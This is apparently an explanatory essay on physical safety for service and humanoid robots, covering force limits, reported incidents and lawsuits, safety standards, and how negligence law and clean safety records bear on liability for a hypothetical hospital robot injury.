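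The parties settled that month on undisclosed terms, according to the newspaper report *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (羊城晚报, 2026). Officials said the robot had been in a test rehearsal and was not yet open to the public. The museum announced the opening of its humanoid exhibit a month after the injury and was still holding shows in August. If the museum counted only public performances, it could leave the girl's injury out of the robot's record.

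The speed formula helps explain why such kicks are so dangerous for small children, whose faces can be at the height of an adult's waist. Nobody has published measurements, but suppose the robot's leg strikes like a 3 kg mass. With the adult values in the table, the foot could hit an abdomen at up to 1.3 metres per second without exceeding the limit. If the limit for a face is 65 N, the foot would have to hit it at less than 0.2 metres per second.

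### The Figure AI lawsuit

One lawsuit concerns forces that a company allegedly measured before anyone was hurt. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports his claim that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. According to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025), he had warned them that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

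The warning was allegedly based on tests. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the filing, says that the company's Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a skull. According to the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, Gruendel also cites a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports that Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance. Figure said it would fight the case in court.

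These claims about force are allegations, and the lawsuit may never settle them, because it is about why Figure dismissed Gruendel. In laboratory tests, breaking an adult's forehead takes several thousand newtons, while the specification's limit for the skull is 130 N. A robot that cannot break a skull could therefore still be much too strong to work near people. If the measurements are accurate, they would matter even if the robot had never touched anyone, because a clean record does not reduce the force it can exert.

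### Limits that do not depend on the record

Designers can limit force without predicting what people will do. The simplest way is to make the arm light and slow. Padding also helps, because a soft cover and the person's hand it presses against act as two springs placed end to end. A pad with a third of the hand's stiffness makes the pair four times softer than the hand alone, which doubles the permitted speed from 1.35 to 2.7 metres per second. The pad must be more than 11 mm thick, or it will be squashed flat before the force reaches 280 N.

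Limits on motor torque, or turning force, cap how hard an arm can keep pushing. If a joint can produce at most 70 newton-metres, it can push with no more than 140 N at a point half a metre away, whatever the controller commands. Engineers can also make position control softer, so that the arm pushes less hard at a given distance from its target. At 300 N per metre instead of 5,000, an arm held 10 cm from its target pushes with 30 N instead of 500 N, but it will also sag under a heavy tray.

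Some protections act before contact. A safety monitor, separate from the main controller, can track the arm's speed and its distance from people and trigger a protective stop. If someone approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs 0.4 seconds to detect them and stop, the monitor must react while the gap is at least 64 cm plus the distance the robot moves in that time.

Barriers at a robot show also have to allow for how far the robot itself may move. 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek) reports in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) that in Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked down an elderly spectator. An amusement park manager told the magazine that his park bans large, fast movements while robots interact with children and assigns both an operator and a safety attendant to each show. But he said that the industry has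 no uniform standard and that such precautions depend entirely on operators' self-discipline.

A force limit supports a stronger claim than a clean record because a working limit applies to every encounter, including kinds that nobody has thought of, while the record shows that injuries were rare in a sample of encounters. The hospital's record could not show whether the controller had learned to tighten its grip or let go when someone pulled. If the gripper's motor cannot squeeze with more than 60 N through a broad, soft surface, neither response can crush a hand, so the hospital no longer needs to know which one the controller learned. The limit still holds when the robot moves to the ward, and it holds after retraining as long as the new software cannot change it.

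Engineers still need evidence that the force limit works, but this is easier to collect. They can press the arm against a force gauge in many postures while commanding full power, and they don't have to guess how patients behave. A force limiter also has an advantage over the simple safety monitors proposed for cars, because it does not have to recognise a dangerous situation.

Safety electronics can still fail. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these parts by how often they fail dangerously. Robot makers commonly aim for performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. They support this figure with duplicated circuits, automatic self-checks and failure data for each component, since no robot's own record could demonstrate it.

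### Where a force limit fails

A joint that can push with at most 140 N at half a metre from its axis can push with 700 N at 10 cm, so fingers caught near the elbow are in much more danger than those caught at the gripper. An arm that is almost straight can also press very hard along its length with little torque, as a person can with locked elbows. Torque limits do not cap the force of an impact, which depends on mass and speed.

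The patient's own movement also counts, because v in the formula is the speed at which the arm and the patient approach each other. Someone who has fallen 20 cm is moving at about 2 metres per second. If their hand hits the hospital's robot arm at that speed, the impact exceeds the limit even if the arm is still.

Heavy loads are harder to reconcile with force limits. A load adds to the robot's effective mass and can fall on someone, and some tasks require large forces. Supporting a 70 kg patient takes nearly 700 N, about five times the clamping limit for a hand. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, expect future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed and note that this is beyond the current standard for collaborative robots, which are designed to work near people. A robot strong enough for this work cannot rely on a low overall force cap and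 has to control where and how it applies force.

Force limits do not protect people from sharp tools, because a sharp tool concentrates the force on a small area. A point of one square millimetre reaches the clamping pressure limit for the back of the hand at about 2 N, the weight of a small cup of water. A robot holding scissors therefore needs a guard or a rule that keeps people away.

Sensors can fail or be in the wrong place. A force sensor in the wrist does not register a hand trapped at the elbow, and Knightscope's security robot recorded no vibration alert when it hit a toddler. Mechanical limits, such as a weak motor or a slipping clutch, do not need a sensor.

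A protective stop can itself be dangerous in a walking robot. When an arm bolted to a table loses power, its brakes usually hold it still, but a humanoid falls over. Prather and Keller put the average weight of current humanoids at 66 kg and warn that a falling one could trap a toddler or an elderly person. If its weight is centred 80 cm above the floor, it releases about 500 joules as it falls. By the specification's figures, a blow to the chest reaches the brief-impact limit at about 1.6 joules. The floor would absorb much of the energy, but even a tiny share of it would hurt a person underneath. A humanoid therefore needs a way to stop that keeps it balanced or lowers it gently, and this depends on the same motors and balancing software that may have just failed.

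### Standards for walking robots

In a report for an IEEE study group, Prather and Keller write that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing. They call stability the critical bottleneck for humanoids. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

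ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill part of the gap. It will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they move on legs or wheels. The standard was a working draft when the project began in 2025, an early stage at which the experts writing it can still change any requirement. It is limited to industrial robots, so even a finished version would not directly cover a humanoid performing kicks for children in a park or museum.

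## Foreseeability in negligence

The main safety standard for industrial robots excludes medical ones, so a court hearing the injured patient's claim would have to work out for itself what reasonable care required of the maker and the hospital. Both defendants would argue, as in premises 5 and 6, that after 20,000 encounters without an injury, a reasonable person would not have expected the harm, so no one is liable.

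### Duty, breach and the extent of liability

To win in negligence, the patient has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused an injury that the law compensates. Judges may consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty to people like the patient. To decide whether the defendant broke that duty, the court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done about the foreseeable risks. Foreseeability also limits which consequences a careless defendant has to pay for. English lawyers call this limit remoteness, and Americans call it proximate cause.

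How specifically a harm must have been foreseeable varies between the stages of a negligence case. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent, because breach depends on the range of injuries that a drunk driver might cause. American courts look much more closely at the particular injury and victim when they decide proximate cause. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty, while New York courts examine the circumstances of each case.

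Neither defendant is likely to avoid liability by arguing that it owed no duty of care. Hospitals owe a duty of care to their patients, and in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) New York's highest court held that a manufacturer can owe one to people who did not buy from it directly. The clean record therefore matters mainly to breach, where the defendants can argue that the risk looked too small to act on, and to remoteness, where they can argue that this was not the sort of harm they had to guard against.

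### The kind of harm and the way it happens

The modern English rule on remoteness comes from a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour. In 1951 the operators of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil, which drifted to a wharf where welders were working. Molten metal set light to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, which it did. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that they were not liable for the fire. Under this rule, a defendant who was careless about one kind of damage does not have to pay for an unforeseeable damage of another kind.

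The result then depends on how broadly a court defines the "kind" of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one boy was severely burned. *Remoteness of Damages*, a law-review note on the case, records that the defence accepted that minor burning might have been foreseeable. The Scottish courts had rejected the claim because an explosion was an unforeseeable type of accident. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that the workers should have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, and that it did not matter that the burning happened in an unexpected way. Lord Reid's description of the lamp as "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way" could also apply to a robot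 arm.

Later that year a factory worker lost a case that looks very similar. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), someone knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten chemicals at about 800°C. The splash hurt nobody. A minute or two later, the heat caused a chemical change in the cover, and the bath erupted over the worker, who was standing nearby. Nobody knew at the time that the material could react this way. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but refused to treat the eruption as a kind of splash.

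The two decisions are hard to reconcile, because both victims suffered burns from something that everyone knew to be hot. One way to reconcile them is to ask what precaution the defendant had neglected in each case. Guarding the lamps would have dealt with the danger that burned the boy, however it reached him. Taking care to avoid splashing might by chance have kept the cover out of the bath, but that precaution addressed a different process from the one that burned the factory worker.

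If the harm is a crushed hand, the patient's case resembles *Hughes*. The maker's lawyers will prefer to emphasise the controller's unexpected reaction to the pull, but that only explains how a known source of danger caused the kind of harm expected of it. To rely on *Doughty*, the maker would need something like a battery that burst into flames on contact with a new disinfectant, because a reasonable engineer guarding patients against a moving arm would not have that chemical reaction in mind.

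American courts have a similar rule. Abungu quotes a Connecticut decision requiring the injury to be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". In another case he cites, a railway engine ran out of control around a circular track after a collision and struck a passenger in a second crash, and the court still held the injury foreseeable. But juries usually decide such questions, and Abungu notes other scholars' warning that two courts could easily classify the same AI accident differently.

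### Six cricket balls in thirty years

A defendant can foresee an injury, do nothing about it and still not be negligent. The standard authority is *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which the House of Lords rejected a claim against a cricket club in Manchester. A batsman had hit a ball over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch, and it struck Miss Stone outside her home, almost 100 yards away. Two club members of more than 30 years' standing called the hit altogether exceptional, according to the legal education website E-lawresources.

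Hodder Education Magazines' *Reasonable foreseeability in Bolton and Gray* reports that the cricket ball that hit Miss Stone in *Bolton v Stone* was only the sixth in 30 years to leave the ground, and that none of the earlier ones had hurt anyone or damaged anything. Despite this clean record, the club could not deny that a ball might hit somebody, because it knew that balls occasionally left the ground. But the Law Lords held that a reasonable club could carry on as before because this happened so rarely. Lord Reid thought the chance of anyone being hit, even over many years, was very small.

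The absence of injuries could not by itself have proved that the risk was small. By the 3/n rule, 30 years without an injury is consistent with a rate as high as one every ten years. The risk was small because a ball had to leave the ground, which happened about once in five years, and then hit someone on the road. The court could estimate each step separately, using evidence from the same ground and the same game. The hospital's record comes from a different building. On the ward, patients grab or fall against the robot in 1 encounter out of 100. This is the equivalent of a ball leaving the ground, and with 1,000 encounters a year it happens ten times a year. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), where balls were reaching the neighbouring houses several times a season, the Court of Appeal did find a cricket club negligent.

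The cost of preventing a risk also affects how small it must be before a reasonable person may ignore it. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), owners of ships burned in the Sydney fire brought their own claim with different evidence, and the Privy Council concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a slight but real risk that the oil could catch fire. The operators lost this time because stopping the leak would have cost them nothing and there was no good reason to let even a slight risk continue. The same fire had been found unforeseeable in the earlier lawsuit, which shows that a finding of foreseeability depends partly on the evidence the claimant presents.

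### Prior incidents and the first victim

American courts have argued at length about whether a business can rely on a record free of incidents when criminals attack customers or visitors on its property. Under the "prior similar incidents" rule, the owner has no duty to provide protection unless something similar has happened there before. Applied to the robot, this rule would nearly make premise 5 a rule of law.

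In *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985), where a gunman had shot a doctor in a hospital car park, the Supreme Court of California rejected the rule that a crime is foreseeable only if similar incidents have already happened on the premises. The court objected that under this rule the first victim always loses, while later victims can recover damages. The rule also gives an owner who knows that a place is dangerous less reason to act before someone gets hurt. Judges also have to decide, with little guidance, how similar and how recent the earlier incidents must be. The court preferred to consider the "totality of the circumstances", which includes the nature and condition of the premises as well as their history.

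The hospital robot illustrates this objection. At the ward's true rate of 1 injury in 200 encounters, the first injury would come after about ten weeks on average. A strict rule would leave that patient without a remedy because of the robot's record in 20,000 encounters with other people in another building. Under the totality test, the patient could argue that the injury was foreseeable because the hospital knew that people on a rehabilitation ward lose their balance and clutch at things.

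But the totality test can make it hard for owners to know when they have done enough, because with hindsight almost any car park has some feature that made a crime foreseeable. California partly retreated from the test in *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993). The court held that a shopping centre did not have to hire security guards unless violent crime there was highly foreseeable, which claimants could rarely show without similar past incidents. The requirement was this strict because guards are expensive, and a lower degree of foreseeability could be enough to require a cheaper precaution.

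The Supreme Court of Louisiana adopted a balancing test of this kind in *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1999). A robber had taken jewellery worth about $19,000 from a customer in the car park of a Sam's Club store. Three comparable crimes had occurred on the store's premises in six and a half years, and the court decided that this was too few to require guards.

These decisions apply imperfectly to robots because they concern an owner's responsibility for a stranger's crime, and courts are reluctant to hold people responsible for what strangers do. A hospital that sends its own robot onto a ward has a weaker claim to that leniency. But weighing the evidence of danger against the burden of the safeguard still makes sense for robots. The hospital could reasonably ask for stronger evidence if the only safeguard were an attendant walking beside every robot all day than if it were a part that a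 technician installs once.

### The cost of a force limiter

The American judge Learned Hand put this balancing into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the injury it would prevent and L the size of the loss. A defendant who leaves the precaution out is negligent if

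B < P × L

Suppose a force limiter for the hospital robot costs $30,000 and would prevent every injury on the ward, and that an average injury costs $20,000. With 1,000 encounters a year, the expected loss depends entirely on the failure probability that goes into the formula:

| Failure probability used | Injuries a year | Expected loss in a year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old building's true rate, 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | $200 | $2,000 |
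| 95% limit from the clean record, 1.5 in 10,000 | 0.15 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Ward's true rate, 1 in 200 | 5 | $100,000 | $1 million |

The limiter costs more than it saves at the old building's rate, but it pays for itself in under four months at the ward's rate. At the 95% limit, a limiter that lasts ten years exactly breaks even.

The parties will argue about which rate a reasonable operator should have used. The defendants will object that 1 in 200 is hindsight, since the hospital can learn that figure only after patients are hurt. The objection is fair, because courts judge a defendant on what it knew or should have known at the time. But the hospital did not know the true rate in the old outpatient building either. Its record supported only the 95% limit, which applied only to that building.

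The hospital could have known how often patients clutch at trolleys, and so could have expected about ten grabs a year. At that rate, the limiter would pay for itself within a year if 15% of grabs injured someone, and within ten years if 1.5% did. The outpatient record could not rule out either figure, but a morning of staged grabs with a dummy would have shown that the true share was far higher. A hospital that neither ran such a test nor fitted the limiter would struggle to argue that its ignorance was reasonable.

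Not everyone accepts that this calculation should decide whether someone was negligent. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid would not consider the difficulty of precautions where the risk was substantial. He thought that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Abungu cites the tort scholar Gregory Keating, who argues that the law should require people to avert physical harm as far as they reasonably can, because such harm disables a person in a way that lost money does not. The patient on the ward also bears the injury while the hospital saves the $30,000. The disagreement makes little difference for this robot, since five crushed hands a year is clearly a substantial risk. It would matter at the 95% limit, where the two sides of the calculation are equal.

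### Is a learned controller's behaviour unforeseeable?

Some legal scholars think courts will find negligence law harder to apply to a machine that learns. Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, calls the actions of AI-based robots "almost inherently unforeseeable". The designers set a goal and the program works out how to reach it, so the designers may be unable to predict or explain what it does. Rachum-Twaig adds that a robot's behaviour is more predictable when it has a well-defined task in a predictable place. Judges would also struggle to set a standard of care while the technology keeps changing.

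Rachum-Twaig wants victims to be compensated. Under the proposed rules, designers and operators would have to monitor their robots, build in emergency brakes, and keep supporting and patching the software. Those who failed to do so would be liable, while those who complied would have a safe harbour, so an injured person would have to prove negligence in the ordinary way. The proposal is sensible, but it undermines its own starting point, because someone who can say beforehand that a robot needs an emergency brake has foreseen that it may do something dangerous.

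Maarten Herbosch, in *Liability of AI Agents* (2025), and Gabriel Weil, in a 2024 paper on catastrophic risk, argue that courts should focus on the category of harm. Abungu summarises both. Herbosch argues that a developer or user can be liable if a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen that category, so negligence law needs refinement but no overhaul. Weil argues that, for proximate cause, it should be enough that the developer could have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. This would change little for a crushed hand, since *Hughes* already leads to the same result.

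Abungu thinks these scholars show that unpredictability need not defeat a claim but do not fully explain why the law should resolve the difficulty in the victim's favour. He argues that it should because developers choose unpredictability. Engineers simplify every problem by deciding what to leave out. A coffee machine's designer, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. AI developers similarly choose large neural networks for their accuracy and give up the ability to explain or predict each output. He concludes that a company that made this choice for commercial reasons should not be able to plead unpredictability as a defence.

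One objection is that the unpredictability comes from the task itself, whatever the developer chooses. Abungu replies that simpler models exist, such as decision trees and systems of written rules, and that developers reject them because they perform less well. This reply is less convincing for robots than for software that scores loan applications. Nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that can guide an arm through a crowded ward using camera images, so the realistic alternative to an opaque controller may be no robot. But the maker of the hospital robot could have kept the opaque controller and limited the robot's force at a lower level of the control system. Abungu's argument is therefore stronger against the failure to limit force than against the use of neural networks.

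Developers might also argue that they followed industry custom. American courts have long held that an industry's customs can fall short of reasonable care, and Abungu relies on those decisions.

Abungu would change the law mainly at the duty stage. In states where judges examine duty case by case, a developer can argue that no one could have anticipated the precise failure, and the judge may dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. Abungu wants judges, when deciding duty, to treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous AI agent as foreseeable to its developer. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Juries would still decide breach and proximate cause on the facts, so a careful developer could still win.

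The proposal covers only systems that plan and carry out several steps with little or no human oversight, so it might not include an arm that only turns images into movements. It would also do little for the patient on the ward, whose difficulty is likely to be proving breach. It would help more if a general-purpose model planned the robot's actions and the company that built the model did not know of the hospital.

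Rane worries more about incentives. She describes a "foreseeability paradox" in which ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, and the companies that could discover it with time and money have the least incentive to look. If ignorance is a defence, a company that tests its product and finds a danger loses that defence. Negligence law partly addresses this by holding defendants to what they should have known, but a court still has to find out what testing would have revealed. Rane proposes presuming that AI is less predictable than people, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. Companies could rebut these presumptions by publishing their analyses, having independent testers cover a representative range of real uses, and reviewing any new use of an approved model. The last of these would have meant reviewing the robot's transfer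 to the ward.

### If unpredictability is foreseeable, is everything?

The injured patient can reply that the maker knew its controller was unpredictable, and Rane, Abungu and Herbosch each supply a version of this argument. But if foreseeing that "something may go wrong" were enough, a maker could never win on foreseeability, however careful it had been.

A description of a risk should count as foresight only if a reasonable person could have used it to choose a precaution. "Something may go wrong" is too vague to justify any precaution except leaving the robot switched off. An engineer who expects that "at any moment, for reasons we cannot list, this arm may push with all the force its motors have" can fit weaker motors, a force limiter or a barrier. The engineer can make that prediction without understanding the controller, because the possible harms depend on the physical machine. An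 arm that can exert 700 newtons can crush, strike or trap a person, whatever causes the software to command that force.

Harms outside that list are still unforeseeable, or at least arguably so. The battery that reacts with disinfectant is one example, and the fuel-saving car that filled a house with exhaust fumes comes close. The need to prove breach also limits liability. A maker that fits a working force limiter, tests it and warns about the remaining risks has foreseen an injury and taken reasonable care against it. If someone is then hurt in a way that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, the maker should win, much as the cricket club did.

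Negligence is harder to judge when a robot lifts patients out of bed, because such a robot cannot have a low force limit. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to use a learned controller for the job at all, given the benefits to patients and the injuries that human carers cause and suffer when lifting them.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. To reduce the uncertainty, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how a group of barristers, solicitors and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos expects the courts to apply existing law. It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) gives the, final version's publication date as 7 July 2026. The statement does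 not bind any court, though lawyers expect it to be influential.

The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that developers or deployers would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes this passage and concludes that more autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely. On this view, premise 5 is a defence only if the *kind* of act was unforeseeable.

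Elsewhere the Taskforce takes a position more favourable to defendants. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, summarises it as saying that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the *manner* of failure difficult to predict. After *Hughes*, that looks like the wrong question. The two passages are consistent if the second concerns breach, because a programmer is not careless for failing to correct a fault that no reasonable programmer would have found. But the maker of a robot does more than program it. Even if nobody could have found the tendency to tighten the grip, the patient can argue that the maker was careless to leave out the force limiter, and the manner of failure hardly matters to that claim.

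A defendant might also argue that the controller's own learning broke the chain of causation between the maker's carelessness and the injury. According to HSF Kramer, the January 2026 draft said this was possible but that courts would probably be slow to accept it. The final statement compares an autonomous AI with a child. An adult who carelessly leaves a child with the means to do harm is usually still liable for what the child does, even if the child acts deliberately. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the Taskforce's position as largely unchanged from the draft, though some topics are covered more fully.

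One of those topics is the non-delegable duty, which a defendant cannot discharge by handing the work to somebody else. Hospitals owe their patients such a duty. The Taskforce's example is an NHS trust that uses another company's AI to help diagnose patients. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. It is less certain that the same reasoning covers a robot that carries trays, because that work is further from treatment. If it does, the hospital's clean record would not protect it from liability for the maker's negligence.

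The Taskforce also warns developers that if a company ought to have recorded its system's inputs and did not, a court may take a generous view of the injured person's evidence. Law Gazette reports that the Taskforce still expects "liability gaps" where claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

### What the maker, the hospital and the patient could have known

As for premise 6, a court would judge each party on its own knowledge. The maker knew how hard the arm could push. It knew, or could have checked, that its training data had no examples of a person hanging from the arm. It could have tested how the robot responded to being grabbed before selling any. It may not have known about the move to the ward, but a company that sells to hospitals should expect its robots to meet patients who fall. A company further from the patient has a stronger argument that it could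 not have foreseen the harm. The Taskforce thinks it unlikely that the developer of a general-purpose model would owe a duty of care over uses that it could not foresee. The developer of a tool for one job is more exposed to liability if it knew, or should have known, that the tool's errors were likely, harmful and hard for users to spot.

The hospital could not examine the controller, and probably could not have understood it. But it knew its patients, chose the date and place of the move, and could have asked the maker whether anyone had tested the arm with people pulling on it. The Taskforce expects courts to look at how a defendant chose and tested its AI, and at whether it should have used AI for the task at all.

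A nurse working beside the robot knows less than either company, but may be the first to see a near miss. If the arm jerks when someone brushes against it and the nurse reports this, the hospital can no longer say that it had no warning. Companies often argue that the person present should have intervened. Tesla argued this in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla, so the argument reduced Tesla's share without eliminating it, although Rane writes that the jury was unconvinced. The argument would be weaker on the ward, where a nurse has only a fraction of a second to react and no equivalent of a steering wheel.

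The patient could have known almost nothing about the risk. English courts can reduce damages when injured people are partly at fault, for example by ignoring a warning, but a patient who loses their balance on a rehabilitation ward is not at fault.

A short exchange between the two companies would have changed both their legal positions. If the maker had warned in its manual that the arm was untested with patients who might grab it, the maker would have a much better defence, and the hospital could hardly justify ignoring that warning by citing 20,000 encounters with outpatients. If the hospital had told the maker about the move and the maker had replied that the arm was suitable for the ward, most of the blame would shift back to the maker.

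## A clean safety record as evidence in court

If the injured patient sues in the United States, the maker and the hospital will want to tell the jury about the 20,000 encounters without an injury, and the patient's lawyer will ask the judge to exclude the figure. Lawyers call proof of a product's earlier accidents, or of their absence, safety-history evidence. American judges developed the conditions for admitting it in cases about garbage trucks, paper machines and ladders, and those conditions closely resemble premises 1 to 4.

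### Twenty-six years without a reported accident

In January 1979 Jerry Jones was on his third day as a garbage collector near Tucson, Arizona. He was riding on the running board of a truck about eight feet wide, in an alley less than ten feet wide, when the driver took a curve sharply and caught Jones's leg between the truck and a fence. Jones sued Pak-Mor, which had built the truck's garbage compactor, because the design made workers ride with their bodies sticking out past the side of the truck. Pak-Mor wanted its president to testify that the company had received no report of a similar injury in 26 years, although thousands of machines with this design were in use. The trial judge did not allow the testimony, and the jury found for Jones.

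The judge had been following a 1936 rule that let Arizona courts hear about earlier accidents but not about their absence. Part of the reason for the rule was that testimony about a clean record would start side disputes about long periods of uneventful use and might take the other side by surprise. Jurors impressed by a good record might also overlook a recent drop in the company's standards.

In *Jones v. Pak-Mor Mfg. Co* (1985), the Arizona Supreme Court abandoned its ban on evidence of a clean safety record. The court quoted a standard treatise, *McCormick on Evidence*, which calls it perverse to tell jurors that one or two other people tripped on a stairwell but not that a thousand walked down it safely. The ban also conflicted with the state's newer rules of evidence. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially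 outweigh its value, but has to weigh them case by case. The court was also concerned that a company would do better not to keep safety records if they could only help the people suing it.

Under the new rule, a company may offer its clean record if it first lays a foundation, or preliminary proof that the evidence is reliable enough to be heard. It has to show that its witness would probably have known about any accidents. Testimony that "we have never heard of any accidents" is generally not enough. The proof could come from a department that investigates accidents, a survey of customers, or data from insurers and regulators. The record must also cover enough use of the relevant kind.

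Pak-Mor persuaded the court to change the law but still lost. It had offered only an absence of reports, and injured workers might have claimed compensation through their employers without Pak-Mor hearing about it. There was also evidence of at least one fairly similar earlier accident.

### The paper mill

In November 1999, Paul Forrest was clearing a paper jam at a mill when a pair of rollers pulled in his hand and crushed his arm. Beloit Corporation had designed and built the machine, called a gloss calender, in 1963. Two mill employees, with 17 and 35 years' service, testified that they knew of no earlier accident like it on that machine. Beloit's lawyer told the jury that this was the only accident anyone knew of in 36 years, and the jury found for Beloit.

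In *Forrest v. Beloit Corporation* (2005), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial. Beloit had sold its calenders to many customers over several decades but had kept no records of injuries on any of them. Forrest could therefore only speculate that workers at other mills had been hurt, which would sound weak to a jury that had just heard from two men who knew the machine. Judge Samuel Alito, now a Supreme Court justice, agreed that the testimony was inadequate. Beloit's lawyer had asked one of the employees only about accidents in which a hand went "through" the machine, and had not asked him whether he would have heard about accidents that happened when he wasn't there.

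The Third Circuit found that most courts had admitted a clean record only when the company's witness could testify to three things:

1. People had used a significant number of substantially identical products in similar circumstances over a period of time.
2. The witness would probably have known of any accidents.
3. The witness knew of none.

The court made an exception for products of which there are only one or a few, because the history of a unique machine is less likely to misrepresent its design. A hospital with a custom-built robot could use this exception. A maker that had sold the same model to 300 hospitals could not rely on the record from only one of them.

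### Four reasons for caution

The Third Circuit also repeated four concerns from the Arizona decision, which explain why judges ask for a foundation at all.

Testimony from a witness who knows of no accidents does not prove that none happened. Premise 1, that the robot has injured no one, can be false even if everyone who supports it is honest.

A general claim of safety is also hard to rebut. The claimant has to point to specific accidents, and may have no way to find them if the company kept no records. Without records, premise 1 is hard to test. Premises 2 and 3 are hard to test too, because the records might also have shown where each machine worked and how the company had changed it.

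Premise 4, that a danger would already have shown up in the safety record, cannot be true in every case, because someone is always the first victim. The Arizona court gave the example of an open hole in a sidewalk, which is obviously dangerous before anyone has fallen into it.

Finally, a record of injuries leaves out near misses. A danger may have arisen many times without hurting anybody, and people who escaped by luck may not know it. The Third Circuit added that careful users and well-trained workers can also keep accidents down. An attendant beside the hospital robot would have the same effect.

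### How large a record courts accept

The Third Circuit listed earlier cases in which judges had admitted clean records covering very different numbers of products. One court accepted testimony about 87 woodcutting machines sold over fifteen years. Others accepted clean records for 200 units of a machine designed in the 1950s, 4,000 satellite dishes, more than 100,000 ladders, and nearly 1.9 million cars made over eight years.

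If all 87 woodcutting machines had been in use for the full fifteen years, their record would cover 1,305 product-years. By the 3/n rule, this would show with 95% confidence that their injury rate was no more than about 2.3 per 1,000 product-years. At that rate, the 87 machines would injure one person every five years on average. If the company sold them at a steady rate over the period, the record covers only about half as many product-years, and the limit doubles to about 4.6 per 1,000.

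The ladder maker's record looks far stronger. If each of its 100,000 ladders lasted ten years, the total would be a million ladder-years, and the limit would be three injuries per million ladder-years. But those years count only if somebody was recording accidents. The company had sold ladders for a century, and nobody established in court how far back its log of claims went. If the log covered 30 of those years and sales were steady, the limit would be about ten per million. The Third Circuit did not set a minimum size for a safety record, and its test does not require a judge to make such calculations.

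### Admitting a record and believing it

Louise Spino was on a ladder cleaning her kitchen ceiling in 1986 when she heard a crack and fell, breaking her leg. She and her husband sued the manufacturer, Tilley, claiming that a leg of the ladder had split because it lacked a device that Tilley fitted to its commercial ladders. Tilley's president testified that he knew of no similar claim, and the jury found for the company. In *Spino v. John S. Tilley Ladder Co* (1997), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the verdict, partly because the trial judge had examined Tilley's claims log and found it comprehensive.

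The Spinos' lawyer had objected that the log would miss ladders that split without hurting anyone and injuries that nobody reported. The trial judge treated this as a question of how much weight the jury should give the evidence, not whether the jury could hear it. The Supreme Court agreed that admitting a clean record does not require anyone to find the product safe. It said the other side should challenge the record in cross-examination and ask the judge to tell jurors what they may use it for.

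Tilley also had other evidence. An expert testified that the crack was older than the accident, and emergency room staff had noted that Spino lost her balance. The safety record supported this account, because if so many ladders had been used without any report of a split leg, it was less likely that a leg had split under her. Justice Ralph Cappy would have let the jury consider the record only on causation, not on whether the design was defective.

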